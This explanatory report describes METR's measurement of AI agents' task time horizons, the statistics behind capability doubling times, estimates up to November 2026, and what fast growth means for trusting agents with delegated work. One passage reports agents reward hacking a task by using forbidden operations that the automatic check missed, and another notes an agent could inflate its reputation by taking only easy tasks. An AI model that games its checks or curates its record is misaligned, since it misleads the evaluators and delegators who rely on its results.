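# The doubling time of AI capability: measurement, extrapolation and what it means for trusting agents

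## What are a capability doubling time and trust in an agent?

A capability doubling time is the time it takes for some measure of what AI systems can do to double. The best-known figure is for the length of the tasks AI agents can complete, measured by how long those tasks take skilled people. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, works out this length by timing people on a range of software tasks and giving AI agents the same tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

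People give these agents real work and the access it requires. Whether they should depends on evidence about the agent, mostly test results and past performance, and that evidence goes out of date. A company that tested an agent in spring may well be using a different model by autumn and giving it bigger jobs.

### Agents and benchmarks

A language model by itself takes in text and produces more text. An agent is an AI model connected to tools so that it can take a series of actions towards a goal. For example, it can run a program, read the error message, change the code and run it again. The software that connects the model to its tools and manages the loop of actions and results is called a scaffold. METR always tests a model together with a scaffold, and changing either one makes a somewhat different agent.

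Most measurements of AI come from benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that yield a score, usually a percentage. Once models solve nearly all of a benchmark, its scores no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones. This is called saturation, and it happened to MMLU, a multiple-choice test whose subjects run from genetics to international law. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3, the best model when the test came out in 2020, scored 43.9% (random guessing gets 25%). GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. That leaves almost no room for improvement, since around 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

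Researchers then write a harder test. When Humanity's Last Exam appeared in early 2025, the best model scored 13.4% on it, while leading models scored about 90% on an older general test that year. The newer test is clearly harder, but there is no common scale to show how much harder. Kwa and colleagues add that test-makers often pick questions because current models fail them, which skews any comparison with people.

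One way round this is to combine many benchmarks statistically. Epoch AI, a research organisation, does so in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single capability score. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out the price: the index has no unit that means anything outside the index. METR went the other way and borrowed a unit from outside AI, the time that a person needs to do the task. (The idea has a precedent in education, where the Lexile Framework ties reading ability to an external scale.)

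### The time horizon

METR estimates time horizons from a fixed set of test tasks, called its task suite, which vary widely in length. The shortest is to pick out the shell script from four files, which takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program for testing trades by a factor of about thirty takes eight hours. Most task lengths come from human baselines, which are timed attempts by skilled people, and METR estimates the rest.

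An agent's time horizon is how long humans take to complete tasks at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a stated rate, such as 50% or 80%. METR makes this prediction by fitting a curve to the agent's successes and failures. The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon. According to Lee, METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. On the central estimate, the agent has about an even chance of completing a software task like those in METR's suite that takes a programmer 12 hours.

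An agent's chance of success can be well above or below 50% on individual tasks near its time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

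The hours in a 12-hour horizon measure a task's difficulty by how long it would take a person. They are often misread as the time the agent spends working, an interpretation METR explicitly rejects. The agent's running time does not enter the calculation. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they look up less and often write code in one go.

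Many short tasks also don't add up to a long one. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. The human in the comparison is a competent newcomer, such as a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who already knew the project would often be much quicker.

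### Doubling time and yearly growth

When METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates, the horizons grow roughly exponentially, multiplying by about the same factor in equal stretches of time. Nguyen and Fithian note that release dates are not used to estimate any one model's horizon, so the exponential pattern is an empirical finding and not a consequence of how horizons are defined.

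The doubling time T is the calendar time in which the fitted trend doubles. If the trend stands at h₀ today, then after t days it stands at

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/T).

Setting t = 365 gives the yearly growth factor, 2^(365/T), with T in days. If T = 196, the horizon doubles 365/196 ≈ 1.86 times a year, which multiplies it by 2^1.86, or about 3.6. An agent horizon of one hour would grow to about three hours and forty minutes in a year.

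METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports three values of T for the same quantity. They differ in how far back the fitted trend goes.

| Trend fitted to models released | Doubling time T | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | about 3.6 times | about 13 times |
| since 2023 | 131 days | about 6.9 times | about 48 times |
| since 2024 | 89 days | about 17 times | about 290 times |

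Comparing rates by their doubling times can mislead, because T is in the exponent, so halving it squares the yearly growth factor. From the same starting point, a trend that doubles every three months will be about twenty times higher after two years than one that doubles every six and a half months, even though the doubling times differ by a factor of only a little more than two. It is harder to tell which rate best describes the present, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities are getting harder to measure.

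The trend is measured across successive models. An individual model's horizon stays about where it was on release unless somebody retrains it or gives it a better scaffold.

### Delegation and trust

Delegation is giving an agent a task together with the authority to act on it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that this authority is essential, and that delegation differs from decomposing a job into pieces because it also assigns responsibility and therefore carries risk. A user can discard an email that an agent has drafted, but an agent with permission to send the email, or to delete a database, can do things that nobody can undo.

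In ordinary speech, to trust an agent is to feel confident in it. According to *In AI We Trust?* (2019), empirical studies of people and machines most often define trust similarly, as an attitude of expecting help when one is uncertain and vulnerable. But the trust people feel doesn't always match how they act. *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2018) cites experiments in which feedback about a system's performance raised the trust that people reported without a matching change in how they used the system. People can also rely on a system they hardly trust, which *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) calls "reliance without trust".

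Trust in an accurate model can still be unwarranted if it has the wrong cause. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who trusts a model because its interface looks good. A well-funded developer may produce both a good interface and an accurate model, so the model may never disappoint this user. But the trust is unwarranted, because the user would keep trusting the model if someone quietly made it worse. In the paper's account, warranted trust is caused by the model's trustworthiness, which is its actual ability to keep to a specific contract.

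For a person deciding what to delegate, the useful sense of trust is justified reliance, which means depending on an agent for a particular task because the evidence supports doing so. Relying on an agent for more than it can do is misuse, and not using a capable agent is disuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers regard trust as a kind of reliance but not mere reliance, and it emphasizes the risk of betrayal. This report can leave open whether software can betray anyone, because either way the person delegating has to decide whether the evidence is good enough.

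How reliable an agent must be depends on the task. METR (2026) warns that a 50% horizon of X hours does not mean that people can delegate any task shorter than X hours. Where mistakes are serious and hard to spot, an agent may need a success rate of 98% or more before automation is worthwhile.

### Two trust assumptions

Evidence about an agent comes from past tasks, which are often easier than the current one. A trust assumption is a condition that must hold for such evidence to justify relying on the agent now. Jacovi and colleagues argue that test data support trust only if they represent the real cases, if circumstances change little over time, and if the metric captures what the user wants. For agents, the first two requirements lead to two assumptions that people make all the time, often without noticing.

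Success on short tasks partly predicts success on long ones, since human task length is a strong predictor of which tasks agents complete. But METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills for any single step. If so, long tasks require an ability that short tasks barely test, and a good record on short tasks may be weak evidence of that ability.

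Evidence is also scarcest for long tasks. Of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR introduced in January 2026, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. Cost is part of the reason. Lee calculates that a single human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour. Track records from actual use can be biased towards easy tasks. Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Its record will look just as good if a cautious employer gives it only easy ones.

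The other assumption is that the agent and its surroundings stay as they were when tested. Developers replace models, and users change scaffolds and add tools. When METR moved its tests to another evaluation platform, the estimated horizon of the model o3 on the original tasks fell from 94 minutes to 78, and METR thought differences in the scaffold were probably part of the reason. This is a mild case, since the gap nearly disappeared on the enlarged suite. Surroundings also change when an outside service fails, a dataset becomes unavailable, or the user revises the instructions halfway through. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that decisions to delegate should not be static.

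Fast growth in capability makes both assumptions harder to rely on. As horizons lengthen, people are tempted to delegate longer tasks, for which there are few tests. New models also arrive quickly. METR's horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, which had come out only two months earlier. An upgrade will often make an agent more likely to succeed, in which case the old success rate merely underestimates the new agent. But if the old agent was judged safe because it could not do something harmful, that evidence may not apply to a more capable successor, which may be able to do it.

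When capability doubles within months, how long a test result remains good evidence depends on whether the user changes the agent or its tasks. Suppose a result is six months old. Since the test, the horizon of the leading agents has grown to about 1.9 times its earlier length on the 196-day trend, or a little over four times on the 89-day trend. The result may be almost as useful as before to someone who still uses the tested agent for the same jobs in the same setting. But a user who has upgraded with each release and lengthened the tasks to match is relying on an agent the test didn't cover, for work up to four times as long.

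## How is a time horizon measured and turned into a doubling time?

METR calculates a doubling time in two stages. It fits a success curve to each agent's results to find the agent's time horizon, then fits a trend line to the horizons of successive models. Kwa and colleagues described this procedure in 2025. METR has since enlarged the task suite and changed some details, but it still uses both stages.

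### Choosing the tasks

The original suite, TH1, had 170 tasks from three sources. METR took 97 of them from HCAST, a collection of software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning problems that take people between one minute and about 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning research problems, each meant to take an expert about eight hours. In one, the agent receives a language model whose embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words) are in the wrong order, and has to recover as much of the model's performance as it can. The other 66 were new tasks that METR named software atomic actions (SWAA), which take people between one and 30 seconds. In one of these, the agent has to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password.

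METR added the very short tasks so that it could include older models. Its first trend estimate covered nine models from 2023 and 2024, tested only on HCAST and RE-Bench. Their horizons doubled about every six months, but the 2024 models alone gave about three months, so the result was too unstable to extrapolate. A longer history required measuring GPT-2 and GPT-3, which fail every task in the suite longer than a minute. To avoid favouring any model, METR wrote 71 short tasks before seeing how models did on them. It then dropped the ones that more than one person had failed.

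Average success rates from METR show how the three sets divide the work. A dash means that the study gives no rate.

| Model | SWAA (1 to 30 seconds) | HCAST (1 minute to about 30 hours) | RE-Bench (8 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 40% | – | – |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 98% | 23% | 0% |
| o1 (December 2024) | 100% | 54% | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 100% | 58% | 4% |
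| o3 (April 2025) | – | 65% | 40% |

The short tasks separate GPT-2 from GPT-3 and are useless after GPT-4, when HCAST takes over. (Some of the short tasks are multiple-choice questions with four options, so GPT-2 got part of its 40% by guessing.)

An HCAST task consists of written instructions, some starting material such as code or data, and a program that scores the result. The tasks are designed to be realistic and to require economically useful skills, not to be as hard as possible. At least one person completed each task, which confirmed that it could be done. METR keeps most of the tasks private so that developers don't train models on them, by accident or on purpose.

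### Timing people

For the HCAST tasks, METR timed professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They worked in the same computer environment as the agents. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and paid them bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. Across all three task sets, the study used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours.

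METR's usual set-up adds between a few seconds and tens of seconds of overhead, which would distort the timing of a two-second task. For the shortest tasks, METR's own staff therefore used a web app that started the clock after the general instructions and stopped it when they chose an answer. In RE-Bench, people had eight hours to get the best score they could, so METR set the length of every task at eight hours and used their average score as the pass mark. They were allowed AI tools, which may have raised the pass mark.

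For each of the other tasks, METR combines the successful times with a geometric mean, multiplying the n times together and taking the nth root. Suppose three people take 30 minutes, one hour and eight hours. The ordinary mean is three hours and ten minutes, mostly because of the slowest person. The geometric mean is about an hour and 35 minutes. The geometric mean suits these data because people's times on a task are roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. METR also found that it predicts agents' success better than the ordinary mean.

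Nearly half the attempts at the longer tasks failed (286 of 558 succeeded), and METR leaves the failures out when it estimates how long a task takes people. It would have needed far more attempts to estimate how the success rate on every task rises with the time allowed. Many people also failed for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as getting bored or lacking the right expertise. The pay scheme made this worse, because a contractor who was unlikely to earn the bonus was better off guessing or giving up early and starting another task. Counting only successes makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, which lowers the horizons of the agents that can do them.

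When METR applied its formula to the people who attempted the tasks, it got a time horizon of about an hour and a half, although it had paid them for up to eight hours a task. The researchers consider this figure artificially low because so many people gave up, and they warn against comparing it directly with the horizons of models.

METR had no successful baseline for 21 of the HCAST tasks, so researchers estimated the length of those tasks from similar tasks and from quality-control runs done under looser conditions. Even a proper baseline includes time that has little to do with the problem itself. METR reviewed recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

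### Running and scoring the agents

Each agent gets the same tools the people had. In the original study, it attempted every task about eight times, and METR now runs each task six times. The runs are repeated because the same agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time.

Most models in the original study ran in a simple scaffold, giving one command at a time until they submitted an answer or reached their usage limit. The model o1 did badly in that scaffold, so METR gave it a more elaborate one. In the new scaffold, o1 wrote a plan, proposed three commands based on the plan and three that ignored it, and rated all six twice. The scaffold then ran the command with the highest average rating. METR developed both scaffolds on separate practice tasks to avoid tuning them to the test. GPT-2 could not run in a scaffold because it can take in too little text at once. METR gave it zeros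 on the longer tasks because GPT-3, a far more capable model, had scored zero on them.

METR scores each run as a pass or a fail. Where the scoring program gives a mark between 0 and 1, METR sets a threshold that represents human performance, and any mark below it is a fail. This is strict on long tasks, since an agent that gets most of the way to the human score on an eight-hour problem still fails. When METR tried using the continuous marks instead, the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from about one hour to nearly two. METR kept pass or fail scoring because an average mark of 0.5 is usually easier to reach than human performance on half the attempts.

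Agents sometimes pass a task by exploiting its scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. One RE-Bench task asks for a language model built without certain standard operations, including division. Some agents used the forbidden operations indirectly, in ways the automatic check could not detect, though METR found that this did not meaningfully change its results. METR now uses language models and keyword searches to look for suspicious behaviour in all runs, and staff look for more by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and change the score where necessary. They also check that the agent was allowed enough text to work with. A full evaluation takes at least one to two weeks.

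### Fitting a success curve

METR now has a success rate for each agent on each task, and a human time for the task. The two are closely related. When METR averaged success rates over all its models, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation between tasks. For a single agent, it describes the relation with a logistic curve:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

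Here p is the predicted chance of success and t is the task's length in human time (in the growth formula earlier, t was calendar time). The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. METR estimates h and β separately for each agent. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is σ(0) = 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

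The equation is easier to read in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. With natural logarithms it becomes

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β.

If an agent has a one-hour horizon and β is 1, its odds of success are 2 to 1 (67%) on a 30-minute task and 1 to 2 (33%) on a two-hour task. If β is 2, the odds become 4 to 1 (80%) and 1 to 4 (20%). The agent with the higher β is more predictable because it succeeds more often on tasks shorter than its horizon and less often on longer ones.

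To find h and β, METR looks for the values that make the agent's actual results most probable. As METR explains in a 2026 account of its statistical model, this means maximising a weighted sum over all tasks,

Σ w × [S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)],

where S is the share of runs that the agent passed and p is the rate that the curve predicts. For one task, the expression in square brackets is largest when p equals S. No curve with only two parameters can match every task exactly, so the fit is a compromise between them.

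The weight w sets how much each task counts in the fit. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, such as making a crossword on a three-by-three grid and on a five-by-five one. An agent that can do one task in a family can probably do the others, so the family provides less information than the same number of unrelated tasks. METR gives each task in a family of n tasks the weight 1/√n. A family of 16 therefore counts four times as much as a single unrelated task, instead of the 16 times it would count with equal weights. The weights matter little in practice, since removing them changes the horizons by less than 10%.

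The fitted curve gives a horizon at any success rate. To find the length at which an agent succeeds with probability p, turn both sides of the odds equation upside down:

(t/h)^β = (1 − p)/p = 1/p − 1.

Taking the βth root and multiplying by h gives

t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

At p = 0.5 the bracket is 1 and the formula returns h. At p = 0.8 it is 1/0.8 − 1 = 1/4, so

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and half if β is 2. In the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which implies a β of almost exactly 1. Across all models, METR found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which implies a β of about 0.86.

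Both horizons are calculated from the same two numbers, so the 80% horizon is not measured separately. METR points out that an agent's estimated 80% horizon can therefore fall when the agent gets better at tasks so long that it passes only a fifth of them. The improvement flattens the whole curve, and a flatter curve predicts more failures on short tasks.

METR adapted this method from item response theory, a branch of statistics used in educational testing. Test analysts usually estimate a question's difficulty from test-takers' answers, so adding new people can change the estimated difficulty and everybody's scores. METR instead bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans, so it can calculate each agent's horizon separately, and adding a new model doesn't change the existing horizons. This requires assuming that difficulty for an agent rises linearly with the logarithm of human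 time, an assumption that Nguyen and Fithian later relaxed.

### From horizons to a doubling time

For the second stage, METR uses only models that were at the frontier when they came out. By January 2026, METR had measured 33 models on the original suite and classed 17 of them as state of the art. A line fitted to all 33 would partly reflect how many small or cheap models METR happened to test.

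Exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. With logarithms to base 2, the line is

log₂ h = a + b × d,

where d is the model's release date, counted in days from some starting point. METR fits it by ordinary least squares, which picks the line that makes the squared vertical distances to the points as small as possible in total. An increase of 1 in log₂ h is one doubling, so the slope b is the number of doublings per day and the doubling time is

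T = 1/b.

Three models from the original study are enough to show the calculation. The horizons are those that METR reports.

| Model | Release date | Days since first model | 50% horizon h | log₂ h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 1106 | 6 November 2023 | 0 | 8.56 minutes | 3.10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 20 June 2024 | 227 | 18.22 minutes | 4.19 |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 395 | 39.21 minutes | 5.29 |

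Between the first model and the last, log₂ h rose by about 2.20 in 395 days, which gives a doubling time of 395/2.20, or about 180 days. The least-squares line through all three models has a slope of 0.00552 doublings per day, so T is 1/0.00552, or about 181 days. That close agreement is partly luck. The first two models give 208 days and the last two give 152, which shows how much a trend over a short period depends on the models at its ends.

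METR prefers an exponential to other curves because it fits well. It explained at least 96% of the variation in log horizon in the original data. METR found that a straight line on the ordinary scale and a hyperbola (a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date) both fitted poorly. The data covered about a dozen frontier models, so the researchers thought a more flexible curve would probably fit noise in the data.

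The choice of success rate hardly affects the doubling time. In the original study, the 80% horizon doubled every 213 days and the 50% horizon every 212. On a logarithmic scale, the 80% horizon lies below the 50% horizon by (log 4)/β. If β stays about the same from one model to the next, so does that gap, and the two horizons double at about the same rate.

### Confidence intervals

A different set of tasks would have given somewhat different horizons. METR estimates how much the horizons would vary with a bootstrap, a method that creates many data sets by drawing items at random from the real one. Items are drawn with replacement, so some appear more than once in a new data set and others not at all.

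METR uses a hierarchical bootstrap, which draws task families, then tasks within each family, then runs within each task. For each resampled data set, METR recalculates the family weights, refits the curves to get new horizons, and fits a new trend line to those horizons. The original study did this 10,000 times. A 95% confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

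The levels are there because the runs are not independent. Each agent has 1,360 results, from eight runs on each of 170 tasks. The eight runs on one task mostly show whether the agent can do that task, and other tasks in the same family add little more evidence. If METR drew from the 1,360 runs as if they were independent, its intervals would be far too narrow.

The original study estimated a doubling time of 212 days, with an interval from 171 to 249 days, or about 19% either way. Intervals for individual models are much wider. On the same suite, METR later gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 56 minutes, with an interval from 28 to 94 minutes. The trend can be more certain than the individual horizons because their errors are shared. If the suite happens to contain tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long. Doubling all three horizons in the worked example would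 add 1 to every value of log₂ h. The line would move up without changing its slope, so the doubling time would still be 181 days.

These intervals account for random variation in which tasks METR used and how each run went. They don't account for uncertainty in anything the bootstrap holds fixed, including the list of models, the shape of the curve and the human time for each task. Uncertainty in the human times seems to have little effect on the trend. When ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for it in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, doubling times changed by less than 10%.

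### What the original study found

The first version of the study covered 13 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. The best horizon rose from a few seconds to just under an hour in that period. The fitted doubling time was 212 days, which is the source of the well-known figure of seven months. A revised version included o3, whose horizon Kwa and colleagues put at around 110 minutes, and gave a doubling time of 207 days.

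METR also checked whether the longer history agreed with the recent data it had started from. Using only the longer tasks and models from 2023 onwards, it got a doubling time of 191 days, within 11% of the figure for the whole period. In the revised version the gap was larger, 172 days against 207 for the whole period, but still within the margin of error. The researchers noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, but they had too few models to tell this from noise.

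Kwa and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better logical reasoning and tool use. They based this on contractors' reviews of every run in five groups of task families, most of them chosen because newer models did much better there than older ones. These reviews can show what changed on those tasks, but not how much each skill contributed to the longer horizons.

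The researchers also sorted two samples of failed runs by cause, one from a GPT-4 model of November 2023 and one from o1. METR reports these counts:

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 1106 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating an action that had already failed | 12 | 2 |
| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Faulty reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
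| Total | 31 | 32 |

The drop in repeated actions is the best quantitative evidence that newer models recover better from mistakes. In one run, GPT-4 Turbo put a backslash in the wrong place in a program, tried many times to repair it and gave up. A later model, the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also had trouble editing a file, but after several failed repairs it rewrote the whole file and succeeded. The increase in abandoned tasks is harder to interpret. o1 could do more of the suite, so the tasks it failed were harder, which may be why it gave up more often.

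The models differed in tool use and reasoning even on single steps. GPT-3 could not follow the required command format, even after a reminder, whereas o1-preview edited files without trouble. When asked for the tallest building in the world in 1972, GPT-4o searched only among buildings completed that year, while o1-preview correctly included older ones.

Even the best models of the time had trouble when they got no feedback on whether an answer was right. Two of the hardest tasks for their length involved working out a hidden function, with a penalty for each test. Agents also tended to guess before looking things up. When told that a provided file explained how to use a piece of software, they typically made up commands and opened the file only after getting an error.

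## How fast is capability doubling now?

The time horizon of leading agents is doubling about every 3.6 months, according to METR's update of 20 November 2026. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) takes the figure from the news site The Information. METR's earlier estimates range from 89 to 212 days, depending on the task suite used and how far back the fitted trend goes.

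| Task suite | Models released | Doubling time | Confidence interval | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TH1 (first version of the study) | 2019 to early 2025 | 212 days | 171 to 249 | about 3.3 times |
| TH1 | 2019 to late 2025 | 196 days | 162 to 223 | about 3.6 times |
| TH1 | 2023 to late 2025 | 165 days | 129 to 211 | about 4.6 times |
| TH1 | 2024 to late 2025 | 109 days | – | about 10 times |
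| TH1.1, with TH1 horizons for the three oldest models | 2019 to late 2025 | 196 days | – | about 3.6 times |
| TH1.1 | 2023 to late 2025 | 131 days | 107 to 161 | about 6.9 times |
| TH1.1 | 2024 to late 2025 | 89 days | – | about 17 times |
| TH1.1 and TH2 | recent models, to November 2026 | about 3.6 months (110 days) | – | about 10 times |

A dash means the figure comes without an interval. Even the figures with intervals are very uncertain. The interval of 107 to 161 days corresponds to growth by a factor of about five to eleven per year.

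### The starting year

The estimated doubling time depends on the starting year, even when the tasks stay the same. On TH1, it is 196 days for models since 2019, 165 days for models since 2023 and 109 days for models since 2024. Replacing TH1 with TH1.1 had a smaller effect, shortening the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

Other analyses of METR's data have reached similar figures. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. After TH1.1 came out, *METR time horizons now 10x year* put growth at about ten times a year, compared with about three times a year before 2024. Those rates correspond to doubling times of about 110 and 230 days.

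On both suites, every later starting year gives a shorter doubling time. This suggests that growth sped up, because if horizons had followed a single exponential since 2019, a later start would sometimes lengthen the doubling time and sometimes shorten it. But the evidence is weaker than it looks because the periods overlap. They all include the strong models of late 2025, which affect the shortest period's trend most because it has the fewest other models.

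The fast growth since 2023 might also partly reflect the scale used to measure it, because a doubling of the horizon may be a bigger improvement at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Getting from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed the two-to-30-minute range between 2023 and early 2025.

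The TH1.1 horizons suggest that growth was faster on the part of the scale where each doubling is harder to achieve. The first GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released 23 months later, has one of 60 minutes. That is a doubling every 5.7 months, mostly on the easier part of the scale. Claude Opus 4.5 came out nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and has a horizon of 320 minutes, a doubling every 3.7 months. Three models are too few to be sure, though. The interval for Opus 4.5 starts at 170 minutes. If its true horizon were that short, the later doubling time would be about six months, and there would be no speed-up.

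### Why TH1.1 gave a faster rate

METR released TH1.1 in January 2026, adding 73 tasks to the suite and removing 15. The total rose from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also changed the definition, the human completion time, or both for 53 of the tasks it kept. Most of the tasks it removed or changed had confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or scoring that agents could easily exploit. The new tasks all came from HCAST. METR had left them out of the original study, and they later passed its quality checks.

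METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured on TH1. It left out the rest for various reasons: some were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the scaffold, and some had been far from the frontier when they came out. These are some of the horizons that METR reports, in minutes:

| Model | Horizon on TH1 | Horizon on TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
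| GPT-4 0314 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 1106 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 (April 2025) | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The estimated horizons of older models went down and those of newer models went up, which makes the trend line steeper. The oldest and newest models came out 986 days apart. Between them, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on TH1, or once every 172 days, and 6.5 times on TH1.1, or once every 151 days. The rest of the drop in doubling time from 165 days to 131 comes from the models in between and from METR fitting the two trends to slightly different sets of models.

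METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, so TH1.1 measures a slightly different trend. It accepts this in exchange for a better suite. The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the TH1 interval of 129 to 211 days. But these intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, and TH1 and TH1.1 share 155 tasks, so one would expect their results to be closer than these intervals suggest.

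The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR reused the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them on the new suite. But the points now fit a straight line slightly less well, as they would if growth had sped up recently.

All these figures date from January 2026. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization (a statistical constraint that keeps a fitted curve from becoming too extreme). The mistake had affected its measurements, so its later horizons for the same models may differ a little.

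### The update of November 2026

Models soon outgrew TH1.1. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* counts 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that would take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. To estimate a 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the agent often fails, and few were left. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

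The chart also omitted some recent models. In 2026 METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those without a published horizon, and it warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

The November update introduced TH2. Some of the new tasks are more open-ended, and METR estimates that some would take people far longer than anything in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Faisal reports that the latest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

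This agrees well with the new doubling time. Going from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to a 40-hour week takes 2.9 doublings. At 3.6 months each, these would take ten and a half months, so we would have expected a model with a 40-hour horizon in early October 2026. The comparison is rough, because it assumes that "a working week" refers to the 50% horizon and it combines a TH1.1 figure with a TH2 one.

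On TH1.1, the doubling time was 4.3 months for the trend since 2023 and 2.9 months for the trend since 2024. The new figure lies between the two. Growth has clearly not gone back to doubling every seven months, but the 2.9-month figure, which METR got from less than two years of releases, may have been partly luck.

### Tasks that need judgment

A computer can check the answers to most of METR's tasks. Developers now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when it succeeds. This works well in programming and mathematics, where a program can check each attempt, but it is harder to use where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction. Fast progress on checkable tasks may therefore be weak evidence of progress in such work.

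METR's update included a task in which models had to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America reports that the METR researchers who scored the designs found none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

METR had already used a test of this second kind in September 2026, when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release (METR, 2026). The test, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, is built on a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. It was one of five tasks that METR ran over ten working days. Another was Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. An agent can measure its progress on the speedrun by timing a training run, but it has no comparable way to check whether a philosophical argument is good.

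Models are also getting better at the judgment tasks. METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while it rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". These grades can't be converted into a doubling time because they rank the models without measuring the gaps between them. Moving up one grade could represent one doubling or five. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish.

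The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them. OpenAI has also found that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite, though people disagree about what this gap means.

### Growth and level in other domains

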